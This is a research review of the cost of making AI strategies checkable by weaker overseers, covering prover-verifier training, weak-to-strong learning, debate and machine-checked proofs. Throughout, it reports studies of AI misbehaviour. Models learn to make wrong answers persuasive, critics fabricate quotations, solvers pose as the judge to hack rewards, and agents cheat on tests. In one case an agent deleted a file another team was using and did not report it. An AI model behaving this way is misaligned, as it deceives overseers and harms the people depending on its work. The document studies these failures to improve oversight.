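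Their tests of the verifier focused on false acceptance, measuring how long a newly trained deceptive prover took to fool it. A similar test for false rejection would take little effort. Researchers could give the final verifier correct solutions from the prover trained only for correctness, and count how many it scored below a typical wrong solution. They could then rewrite those solutions more clearly without changing the method. If the verifier still rejected a solution, the cause would more likely be the method than the writing.

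### A separate solver and translator

Kim and Lee tried to remove the tax by splitting the prover's job in two. They trained a solver on correct answers alone, then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work in a form a weaker verifier would accept while keeping the same final answer. A deceptive translator was given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion.

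The researchers also trained an ordinary prover like the one Kirchner and colleagues used, and tested everything on 1,024 school arithmetic problems. The table shows retained gain relative to the solver.

| System | Accuracy | Retained gain | Legibility tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 9.6% | 0% | |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% | 100% | |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% | 27% | 34.7 points |
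| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 points |

The ordinary game lost nearly three-quarters of the improvement. With this many test problems, sampling chance could move each score by about 3 points, so it cannot explain a difference of 34.7. But the result may be due more to this version of the game than to checking in general. Kim and Lee used a much weaker model than the original experiment, changed the learning algorithm and the reward scaling, and told the deceptive prover the correct answer. They stopped in the fourth round because the deceptive prover could no longer match the honest one's scores.

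The ordinary prover also had to write its proof straight away, while the translator could read the solver's finished working. Kim and Lee suggest that this lack of private reasoning may be another main cause of the tax. They could separate the two explanations by letting an ordinary prover work the problem out first and showing the verifier only the final write-up. Current models usually reason at length before they answer, so the tax might be much smaller for a prover built on one of them.

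The translator's near-perfect result was almost guaranteed. It was given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time on the test problems. Its retained gain is the same figure by coincidence. A system that copies 99.8% of the solver's answers cannot score more than 0.2 percentage points below the solver. Making the rewritten solutions easier to check is harder, and the evidence that the translator does this is limited. The deceptive translator needed more training to fool the second verifier than the first, and the honest translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but no people tested them.

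One of the paper's own examples raises doubts, because the shorter honest solution leaves out the step that would distinguish it from the deceptive one. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question is how many it lends in total. After eight rounds, the honest and deceptive translators both work out 42 and 126. The honest translator then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition, while the deceptive one gives 126.

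The accuracy figures also include correct answers that the verifier would reject. If, for example, the verifier rejected 10% of the correct solutions, an overseer who used only accepted solutions would have correct answers to about 51% of the problems, not 56.9%. The table therefore shows how training for a checker affects the model's answers, but not how many correct answers the checker then rejects.

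The translator can also match the solver's final answer without keeping its reasoning. The translator was instructed to keep the reasoning, but its reward depended only on the answer and the verifier's score. This hardly matters for arithmetic, because a valid proof is a good reason to believe an answer however the solver found it. It would matter for a plan that an agent is about to carry out. If a chess program chose a move to prepare a sacrifice many moves later, a translator could justify the move as developing a bishop, and the overseer would approve it for a reason unrelated to why the program chose it.

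Splitting the work between a solver and a translator also gives up the main protection of approval-based training, because the solver learns from outcomes alone. In the programming task from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent could write easy tests for its own code. A solver trained on outcomes would presumably learn to do this, and a translator could then write a clear explanation of the result. The method suits tasks where the reward is reliable and the only problem is that people cannot follow the solution.

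### Learning from a weaker teacher

An older line of work has the weaker model teach instead of check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. If $J_w$ is the small model's score, $J_s$ the score of the student it taught, and $J_c$ the score of the copy with correct labels, then their measure, which resembles retained gain but starts from the teacher's score, is

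$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{J_s-J_w}{J_c-J_w}$$

If the teacher solves 30% of problems, its student 50%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 40% of the gap.

Across 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, students nearly always did better than their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

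The chess results are the most relevant to rejected strategies. The models had to find the first move of a puzzle, and the teacher labelled each puzzle with the move it would play. With the smallest teachers, students recovered almost none of the gap. When teacher and student were close in size, students could recover more than 40%. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap in chess but a larger share on the language tasks.

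A weaker player often misses the best move in a puzzle, so the teacher's label steers the student towards a different move. The student therefore loses good moves, which has nothing to do with clear writing. However, the student could never propose its own move and ask for approval, so the experiment probably overestimates the loss, as training on human games does.

Burns and colleagues reduced the chess loss by adding two intermediate-sized models between teacher and student, each teaching the next. This helped the largest students most. It made little difference on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences, where a wide gap between teacher and student had not been the problem.

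On the language tasks, rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagreed, produced a much larger improvement. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives some theoretical support for letting the student disagree. It traces the limits of this kind of learning to the teacher's quality and to training the student too long on the teacher's labels, and proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. But this approach recovers good strategies by letting the student escape the teacher's oversight, so it also lets bad strategies through when the student is confidently wrong.

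These students may also have had an easier task than a future system would. Burns and colleagues point out that the large models' original training data probably included similar tasks done at a human level. If so, a weak teacher only had to draw out a skill the student already had. No such examples would exist for a strategy people had never thought of.

Newer work shows how much the loss can depend on the training method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem with the same teacher and student. After five days and about $18,000 of computing, they had a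 method that recovered 97%. In this case, most of the loss that seemed to come from the weak teacher came from the training method.

An overseer without the true answers still could not expect to reach 97%, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against those answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the same method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method had recovered 78% of the gap in the small-scale experiment, but it improved the larger model's score by only half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

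The student's earlier training also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used reinforcement learning on Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, science and graph problems. Some models quickly reached the highest reward by memorising answers that their reasoning did not justify, and they did not improve on new problems. Models first trained on worked examples of explicit reasoning could learn under the same weak supervision. A researcher who measured the loss with only one model could therefore blame the supervisor for a weakness in the student.

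### The cost of readable reasoning

Developers sometimes make a model's reasoning easier to read without using a checker to judge whether it is right. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewarding a reasoning model for keeping to one language. The reward kept the language of a 7-billion-parameter version consistent, whereas without it the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With the reward, the model's mathematics score was about the same and its coding score dropped slightly.

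This experiment measures more directly how much performance a model loses by writing readably, because the reward concerned only the language of the reasoning. It suggests that the loss can be small. It provides little evidence about rejected strategies, because a model can express the same method in one language or in two, although some steps may have come more easily in a mixture. The experiment covered one small model, and a slight drop on one benchmark could be chance.

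Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared existing models instead of training new ones. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, from 12 openly available models. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests. They then cut the traces short at different points and asked two much smaller models to finish the job. If $\mu(x)$ is the small models' average accuracy after they have seen the first $x$ percent of a trace, the main measure, transfer utility, is roughly

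$$\text{transfer utility}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{x\in\{2,4,\dots,100\}}\mu(x)$$

A trace scores well if it guides a weaker model toward the correct answer early. The researchers used only problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, so wrong answers could not lower a model's score.

More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the problems correctly but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy at 70% but ranked first for transfer utility. The correlation was nearly the same, −0.37, after adjusting for trace length.

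Roytburg and colleagues give a range of −0.42 to −0.36 for the correlation, which is too narrow for conclusions about models in general. If each of the 12 models counts as one observation, a correlation of −0.39 would have a 95% interval from about −0.79 to +0.24. The models' ranks in the paper's overall table give a correlation of only about −0.17.

Even a firmly established correlation between accuracy and readability across the 12 models would not show how much accuracy a model loses from training for clear reasoning. The models differ in size, training data and how much their developers cared about short outputs, and any of these could affect both accuracy and readability. For example, the correlation would be negative if the developers of the strongest models chose to train for brevity instead of clarity, even if every developer could have made its model's reasoning clearer without losing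 accuracy. To measure the loss, researchers have to train the same model with and without a reward for clear reasoning and compare the accuracy of the two.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment of nearly that kind. During training, a second model receives the first part of the reasoning from the model being trained and has to finish the problem. If it gets the right answer, the model being trained earns an extra reward. This resembles the version of approval in which the overseer completes the task and bases approval on the result, so it is open to reward hacking in the same way. Roytburg and colleagues report that such training has improved models' capabilities, though their correlation might suggest the opposite, but it has not been shown to make the reasoning easier to check.

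The study of the 12 models contains some evidence about false rejection. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to read complete traces and flag the wrong ones. They measured precision, the share of flagged traces that were actually wrong. The remaining flagged traces were false rejections. On mathematics, models with higher transfer utility had a smaller share of false rejections among their flagged traces. With one of the small models as monitor, the rank correlation between transfer utility and precision was 0.90 when the researchers had planted the errors and 0.87 when the errors were the models' own. Adjusting for length reduced these correlations to 0.84 and 0.48.

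The difference between the two kinds of error was largest on the law-school logic problems. The monitor's precision varied by 80 percentage points depending on which model had written the traces, while the share of wrong traces it caught varied by only 18. Reasoning that was hard to use therefore seems mainly to have caused the monitor to reject correct work. However, precision also depends on how many of the traces are wrong, so these figures are not false rejection rates. Terse writing may also have caused as many of the monitor's errors as unfamiliar methods did. On graduate-level science, the link with transfer utility disappeared after the adjustment for length. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, since a small model that lacks a scientific fact cannot check it, however clearly the trace presents it.

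## Testing how much explanation, debate and proof checking recover

Developers can also reduce false rejection by helping the overseer judge, instead of training the system to suit the overseer's limits. The system can explain its strategy, a second AI model can criticise it, or a computer can check a proof that the strategy works. Some of this help probably works, since chess grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its analysis. But an aid that makes good strategies look better may also make bad ones look better.

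### How to test an aid

A researcher asks overseers to judge the same set of unfamiliar strategies, some valid and some harmful. For each strategy, half of the overseers get an aid, such as an explanation, a debate or a proof checker, and half do not, so nobody judges the same strategy twice. The researcher reports the false rejection and false acceptance rates with and without the aid.

In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, the overseer rejected 70% of the 200 unfamiliar valid strategies, each worth 5 points, and accepted 10% of the 100 harmful ones, each of which would do 40 points of damage. Suppose explanations from the agent lower the rejection rate for valid strategies to 40% but raise the acceptance rate for harmful ones to 25%.

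| | Without explanations | With explanations | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strategies rejected | 140 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 300 points recovered |
| Harmful strategies accepted | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 600 points of harm admitted |

The overseer would do better without the explanations, even though they raise its overall accuracy on these 300 proposals from 50% to 65%.

In signal detection terms, the overseer's ability to tell valid strategies from harmful ones, $d'$, rises only from 0.76 to 0.93, while its strictness, $c$, falls from 0.90 to 0.21. The explanations contain a little useful information, but mostly they make the overseer more lenient. If the overseer read them and still accepted only 10% of the harmful strategies, the false rejection rate would be about 64%, which would recover about 60 points with no extra harm.

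The harmful strategies need explanations as persuasive as the agent can make them. An agent in training earns reward for winning approval, so it may learn to explain harmful strategies well, and a test with clumsy explanations would miss that risk. Overseers without the aid should have as much time as those with it. Another group could read equally long and polished explanations that contain no relevant information. If that group also accepted more strategies than the unaided overseers, the researcher would know that some of the aid's effect was persuasion.

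With 100 harmful strategies judged once in each condition, a rise from 10% to 25% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 430 strategies.

### Explanations and persuasion

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small language models on rewards that imitated human judgements of reading-comprehension answers and computer programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

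Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried. The main measures were correctness, approval, overall error and false acceptance, so they do not show separately whether people also rejected more right answers.

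Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training setup (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not recognise the right answer. Under these conditions, the model could learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one setting and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

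The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading answers. They are better evidence of how persuasive text affects people, because the human evaluators accepted more wrong answers even though they had the full passage. However, the evaluators had only three minutes to search the passage, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

A researcher can isolate persuasion by having the same explainer argue for the truth half the time and for a falsehood the other half. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this with claims about little-known technologies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one of two statements, and a judge could ask it questions before choosing between them. In one experiment, the judge was a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold either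 a true or a false general belief about the topic. Hearing the argument reduced the judge's accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raised it from 11% to 21% when the belief was false. The arguments moved the judge away from its initial belief, whether true or false, and overall accuracy did not improve. Human judges did not improve either, scoring 51% before the argument and 49% after it.

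Explanations are more useful when the explainer chooses its own answer and is usually right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Opus 4.6 solved about 60% of them, while the judge, Opus 4.5, could solve only 29% by itself. When the judge saw only the proposed answer, it rejected 25 of the 72 correct ones (35%). Judges who saw only the answer sometimes inferred a wrong rule and rejected the right answer for breaking it, which closely resembles an overseer rejecting a valid strategy they cannot follow.

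When the solver also defended its answer, the judge rejected 3 of the 72 correct answers, down from 25, but accepted 33 of the 47 wrong ones, up from 19. The defence made the judge much more lenient, but also better at telling right from wrong, with $d'$ rising from about 0.6 to 1.2. With the values from the 10,000-proposal example, the 22 recovered answers would gain 110 points and the 14 extra false acceptances would lose 560.

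An explanation may help the overseer judge correctly and still differ from the agent's real reason for acting, for example when a separate translator writes it.

### Debate with a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 to counter one-sided persuasion. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, honest arguments should have the advantage. Debate can also narrow the question. If a critic objects that a strange chess move loses a pawn, the agent might answer with the sequence that wins it back. The overseer can check that sequence even if it cannot evaluate the whole position.

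Early debate experiments gave mixed results. As Carro and colleagues summarise them, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debaters in the Khan study could help just by quoting the hidden text. An overseer with an unfamiliar strategy is usually closer to the judges in the Kenton study, because the overseer can see the strategy but not why it works.

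Elasky and colleagues tested a version in which everyone sees the same information and the critic may agree or disagree with the proposed answer. They used the puzzles and 976 competitive-programming problems, with a large Qwen model proposing and criticising and a smaller one judging. The table gives error rates calculated from the published shares of right and wrong verdicts.

| What the judge saw | Correct puzzles rejected | Wrong puzzles accepted | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
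|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 35% | 40% | 6% | 65% |
| Answer and its defence | 4% | 70% | 5% | 61% |
| Answer and one critique | 1% | 49% | 5% | 30% |
| Full debate | 1% | 47% | 5% | 33% |

On the puzzles, a single critique removed almost all the false rejections and let through far fewer wrong answers than the solver's defence did. The critic often agreed with correct answers, which countered the judge's tendency to reject them. On the programs, the judge had made few false rejections, and the critique mainly helped it catch wrong answers. In one case the critic argued that a program accepted totals too small to be possible, and the judge confirmed this with an input that neither side had tried. Further rounds of argument hardly changed the verdicts.

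Debate was not clearly better overall than a one-sided defence for two of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections without checking them. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With full debate, the smallest judge rejected fewer correct programs than when it saw only the answer (12%, down from 21%) but accepted more wrong ones (43%, up from 32%), so its overall error rate fell only from 25% to 22%.

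A critic can also cause false rejections. One critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that updated a counter, then claimed that the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. The weakest model used as a critic objected to about 16% of correct programs.

An experiment can also exaggerate the benefit of an aid by comparing it with an overseer who has bad instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and check the answer independently, and some judges invented bugs in correct code. A simpler prompt made the judge in the larger Qwen pair better at assessing a defended answer and roughly halved the apparent advantage of debate.

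These results cover correct answers in general, and nobody rated how unfamiliar the answers were. A critic that shares the judge's blind spots might reject the same unusual solutions.

### Human judges and prior beliefs

Human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate. This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for a difference between debate and one-sided argument is weaker. The published percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the one-sided group. The groups' final scores differed by only 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points, and the debate group had started lower.

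The main results give only overall accuracy. Judges had to choose between a true statement and a false one, so every mistake both rejected a true statement and accepted a false one. A researcher studying false rejection would need to let judges accept or reject each statement separately.

The results for AI judges with false beliefs are more relevant to unfamiliar strategies, because an overseer may start out convinced that a good strategy is bad. Debate reduced accuracy from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, but that judge was still usually wrong. The judges were instructed to hold their false beliefs, which is only a rough substitute for real belief, and some may simply have been following the instruction. Still, debate may do little for a strategy that the overseer is already sure it should reject.

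### Debate during training

During training, debaters can also learn what convinces the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In one version, the judge assessed each solution alone. In another, a critic, trained alongside the solver, argued that the solution was wrong. For comparison, they also trained a model on the known answers.

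| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic reduced the training gap from 4.7 points to 2.6, recovering about 45% of it. The untrained solver scored slightly below 67%. If it scored 65%, the critic raised the share of the gain retained from 62% to 79%.

Peak accuracy understates the benefit of the critic. Without one, the solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge, and its accuracy fell as training continued. Developers without the correct answers could not have told when to stop training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

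Kenton and colleagues combine the judge's two kinds of error into a single score, so their main results do not include a false rejection rate. But their early runs suggest that a critic can cause many false rejections. With no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, although many of the solutions were probably correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

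When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and accuse the solver of mistakes it had not made. Letting the solver rebut the critic then improved both the judge's performance and the solver's accuracy. Rebuttals had made little difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, but the critics in those tests had not been trained to win. An overseer may need to hear the agent's rebuttal once the critic has learned to mislead.

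### Proofs that nobody has read

Explanation and debate depend on an overseer weighing the arguments, but a machine-checked proof lets the overseer accept an argument without reading it. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

People have used Lean to check work they did not fully understand. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections. According to Lean's slides (2026), the team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

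A much larger case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read it. The people who develop and use Lean certified the proof the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after four checks:

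1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also reports that the proof relies only on three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because an author could add the hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. One independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

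A checker can have bugs, and an AI system rewarded for passing it might learn to exploit them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers, describes a short spike in discovered bugs in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug unless someone asked it to. Using several independent checkers reduces the risk. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann proof have also been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

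Machine checking also rejects correct arguments that leave out steps an expert would fill in. Someone has to write out those steps, but AI models can now do much of this work. Anthropic had Claude formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which it did in eleven days of largely autonomous work. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only code they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

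Somebody must still check that statement, because a proof of the wrong theorem also passes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warns that readers need to test AI-written code before relying on it. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 results have Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but an overseer who saw only that the code had passed could easily have approved the wrong result.

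Practical goals are often harder to state than theorems. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that sorts a list and requires a proof that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because the requirement doesn't say that the output must contain the original items. Many goals, such as running a company well or choosing a promising experiment, have no adequate formal statement. Even in Go, where the rules are exact, AlphaGo could only estimate the chance that move 37 would lead to a win and had no proof that it would.

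Explanations can lead an overseer to accept more harmful strategies along with more valid ones. Proof checking avoids this problem when someone can state the goal correctly. It also avoids a weakness of prediction markets, whose traders may correctly forecast that a reward hack will score well. Suppose that 28 of the 140 valid strategies rejected in the 10,000-proposal example came with machine-checked proofs. The overseer could recover 140 points without understanding any of them, and would admit no extra harm if the proven statements covered everything that mattered. But a single harmful strategy that satisfied an incomplete statement would cancel the gain from eight valid ones.

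## Weighing the loss against the harm that rejection prevents

Where no proof is available, overseers will still encounter strategies that nobody can confirm are valid. Whether to reject them depends on how many are valid, how much benefit the valid ones bring and how much damage the others do.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an overseer cannot tell good unfamiliar strategies from bad ones at all, and can only accept them all or refuse them all. Let $v$ be the share that is valid, $g$ the average gain from a valid one and $h$ the average harm from a bad one, both compared with what the system would do otherwise. Accepting them pays if

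$$v\,g>(1-v)\,h,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad v>\frac{h}{h+g}$$

If each valid strategy gains 5 points and each harmful one does 40 points of damage, the overseer should accept unfamiliar strategies only when more than 40/45, or 89%, of them are valid. That is more than eight valid strategies for every harmful one. In the example of 10,000 proposals, 200 of the 300 unfamiliar ones were valid, or 67%. Accepting all 300 would gain 1,000 points and do 4,000 points of damage, so the overseer should refuse them. Accepting them would be better if each harmful strategy did less than 10 points of damage, because the 100 harmful ones would then do less than 1,000 points of damage in total.

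An overseer who can partly distinguish valid strategies from harmful ones can do better than refusing everything unfamiliar, but only if they distinguish them well enough. The overseer in the example accepted 30% of the valid strategies and 10% of the harmful ones, so a valid strategy was three times as likely to be accepted. This raised the ratio of valid to harmful strategies from two to one overall to six to one among those accepted. Refusing everything unfamiliar still did slightly better, because the ratio had to exceed eight to one for accepting strategies to be worthwhile. To reach that, this overseer would have to be more than four times as likely to accept a valid strategy as a harmful one.

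The rule treats each decision in isolation, but in training, accepting a strategy makes it more common. If 95% of the unfamiliar strategies are valid at first, accepting them looks safe. But reward hacks often earn more reward than honest work, so training may spread them faster. If they grow from 5% of the unfamiliar strategies to 20%, the valid share drops to 80% and acceptance does more harm than good. A developer who uses the rule in training therefore has to keep measuring $v$.

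### Rare gains and rare disasters

The averages $g$ and $h$ can depend on a single case. The table shows how the results for the 300 unfamiliar proposals change if one valid strategy is worth 5,000 points, if one harmful strategy does 10,000 points of damage, or if both are true.

| | Average gain | Average harm | Valid share needed | Net effect of accepting all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 40 | 89% | −3,000 |
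| One very large gain | 30 | 40 | 57% | +1,995 |
| One disaster | 5 | 140 | 97% | −12,960 |
| Both | 30 | 140 | 82% | −7,965 |

The valid share is 67% in every row, yet one exceptional strategy is enough to reverse the decision. A small trial would probably miss such a strategy. Even if 100 harmful strategies caused no disaster, the true disaster rate among harmful strategies could still be about 3%. If each disaster does 10,000 points of harm, that rate would add 300 points to the average harm.

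Reports from users suggest that harm is very uneven. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents. A language model rated 40.7% of the incidents as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. If the four levels count as 0, 5, 40 and 1,000 points of harm, the average is about 43 points, and severe cases account for four-fifths of it. If a severe case counts as 10,000 points, the average is about 349, and the threshold for a gain of 5 rises from 90% to 99%. Nobody verified these reports, and people may be more likely to post about bad incidents than trivial ones, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The point values are invented, but any plausible set would make the result depend mostly on the rarest category.

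The rule stops being useful for the worst disasters, because applying it means guessing how likely they are. Suppose a disaster does a million points of harm. A one-in-a-million chance of it adds 1 point to the average harm of accepting a strategy, and a one-in-10,000 chance adds 100. Showing that the chance is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a disaster, and nobody could run those trials safely outside a simulator.

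Refusing a good strategy also loses less when it only delays the benefit. If an overseer refuses a strategy today and comes to understand it next year, the loss is one year's benefit. If that is 1 point out of the 5, the threshold rises from 89% to 98%. This favours caution when the harm is irreversible and the opportunity will last. This reasoning does not apply to a strategy that only works now, or to one that training must find before it can discover anything better.

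### Evidence on the valid share

The valid share is the hardest of the three quantities to find, and published cheating rates look like an obvious source. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Models from one developer can also differ widely. Two of Google's newer models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

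These rates cover all runs, and in most runs an agent probably does something that people understand. The rates therefore don't show how often a strategy is valid when people cannot understand it, and they are not enough reason to accept whatever the first model proposes and refuse whatever Gemini 3.8 Flash proposes. Suppose one model cheats in 8 of 1,000 runs, always in ways that nobody understands, and uses an honest method that nobody understands in 12 others. Only 60% of the strategies that people cannot understand (12 of 20) are valid. Suppose another model cheats in 628 of 1,000 runs, but 625 of the cheats are obvious, and it uses an honest method that nobody understands in 57 others. Then 95% of the strategies that people cannot understand (57 of 60) are valid, so an overseer could more safely accept one from this model, even though it cheats far more often.

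The cheats in such tests are also ones that somebody recognised, but the cheats that matter most for $v$ are the ones that testers would miss. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, which anyone can see is wrong.

The rate of cheating among successful runs is a closer measure, since training rewards success. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time on average but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. One earlier audit found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. The rates may differ partly because the audits counted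 different things and some searched more thoroughly than others.

A model's cheating rate also depends on its circumstances. In the same study, warnings and stricter rules cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 33% of agents cheated when they had no record of their teammates' work, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If an overseer measured $v$ in the first setting and used it in the second, the estimate would be badly wrong.

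Asking the models does not solve the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. When asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. AISI regards the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. It also found no clear trend with capability that would help predict the next model's rate.

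A direct measurement would take a sample of the disputed strategies and investigate each one at length. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did this for programs that passed the tests used in training but failed a larger set. For one model, an audit under written rules confirmed that 47.6% of 2,821 such programs were really wrong. For two other models the figures were 45.4% and 62.8%. These programs were short enough for an auditor to work through, so the study shows that the method is practical but does not give a value of $v$ for strategies that nobody understands. The figures also vary between models, so one model's figure is not a safe estimate for another.

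The sample would have to be fairly large. If investigators checked 100 unfamiliar strategies and found 95 valid, the 95% interval would run from about 89% to 98%, and its lower end would barely clear the threshold in the example. Unresolved cases add more uncertainty. With 85 valid, 5 harmful and 10 that nobody could classify, the valid share in the sample could be between 85% and 95%. The unresolved strategies are likely to be the strangest, which are the ones in question.

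### The dispute over whether the loss is worth bearing

Farquhar and colleagues, who designed MONA, did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They wrote that these systems could do only limited harm, and that developers should first improve their monitoring and fix the reward hacks they found. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them all.

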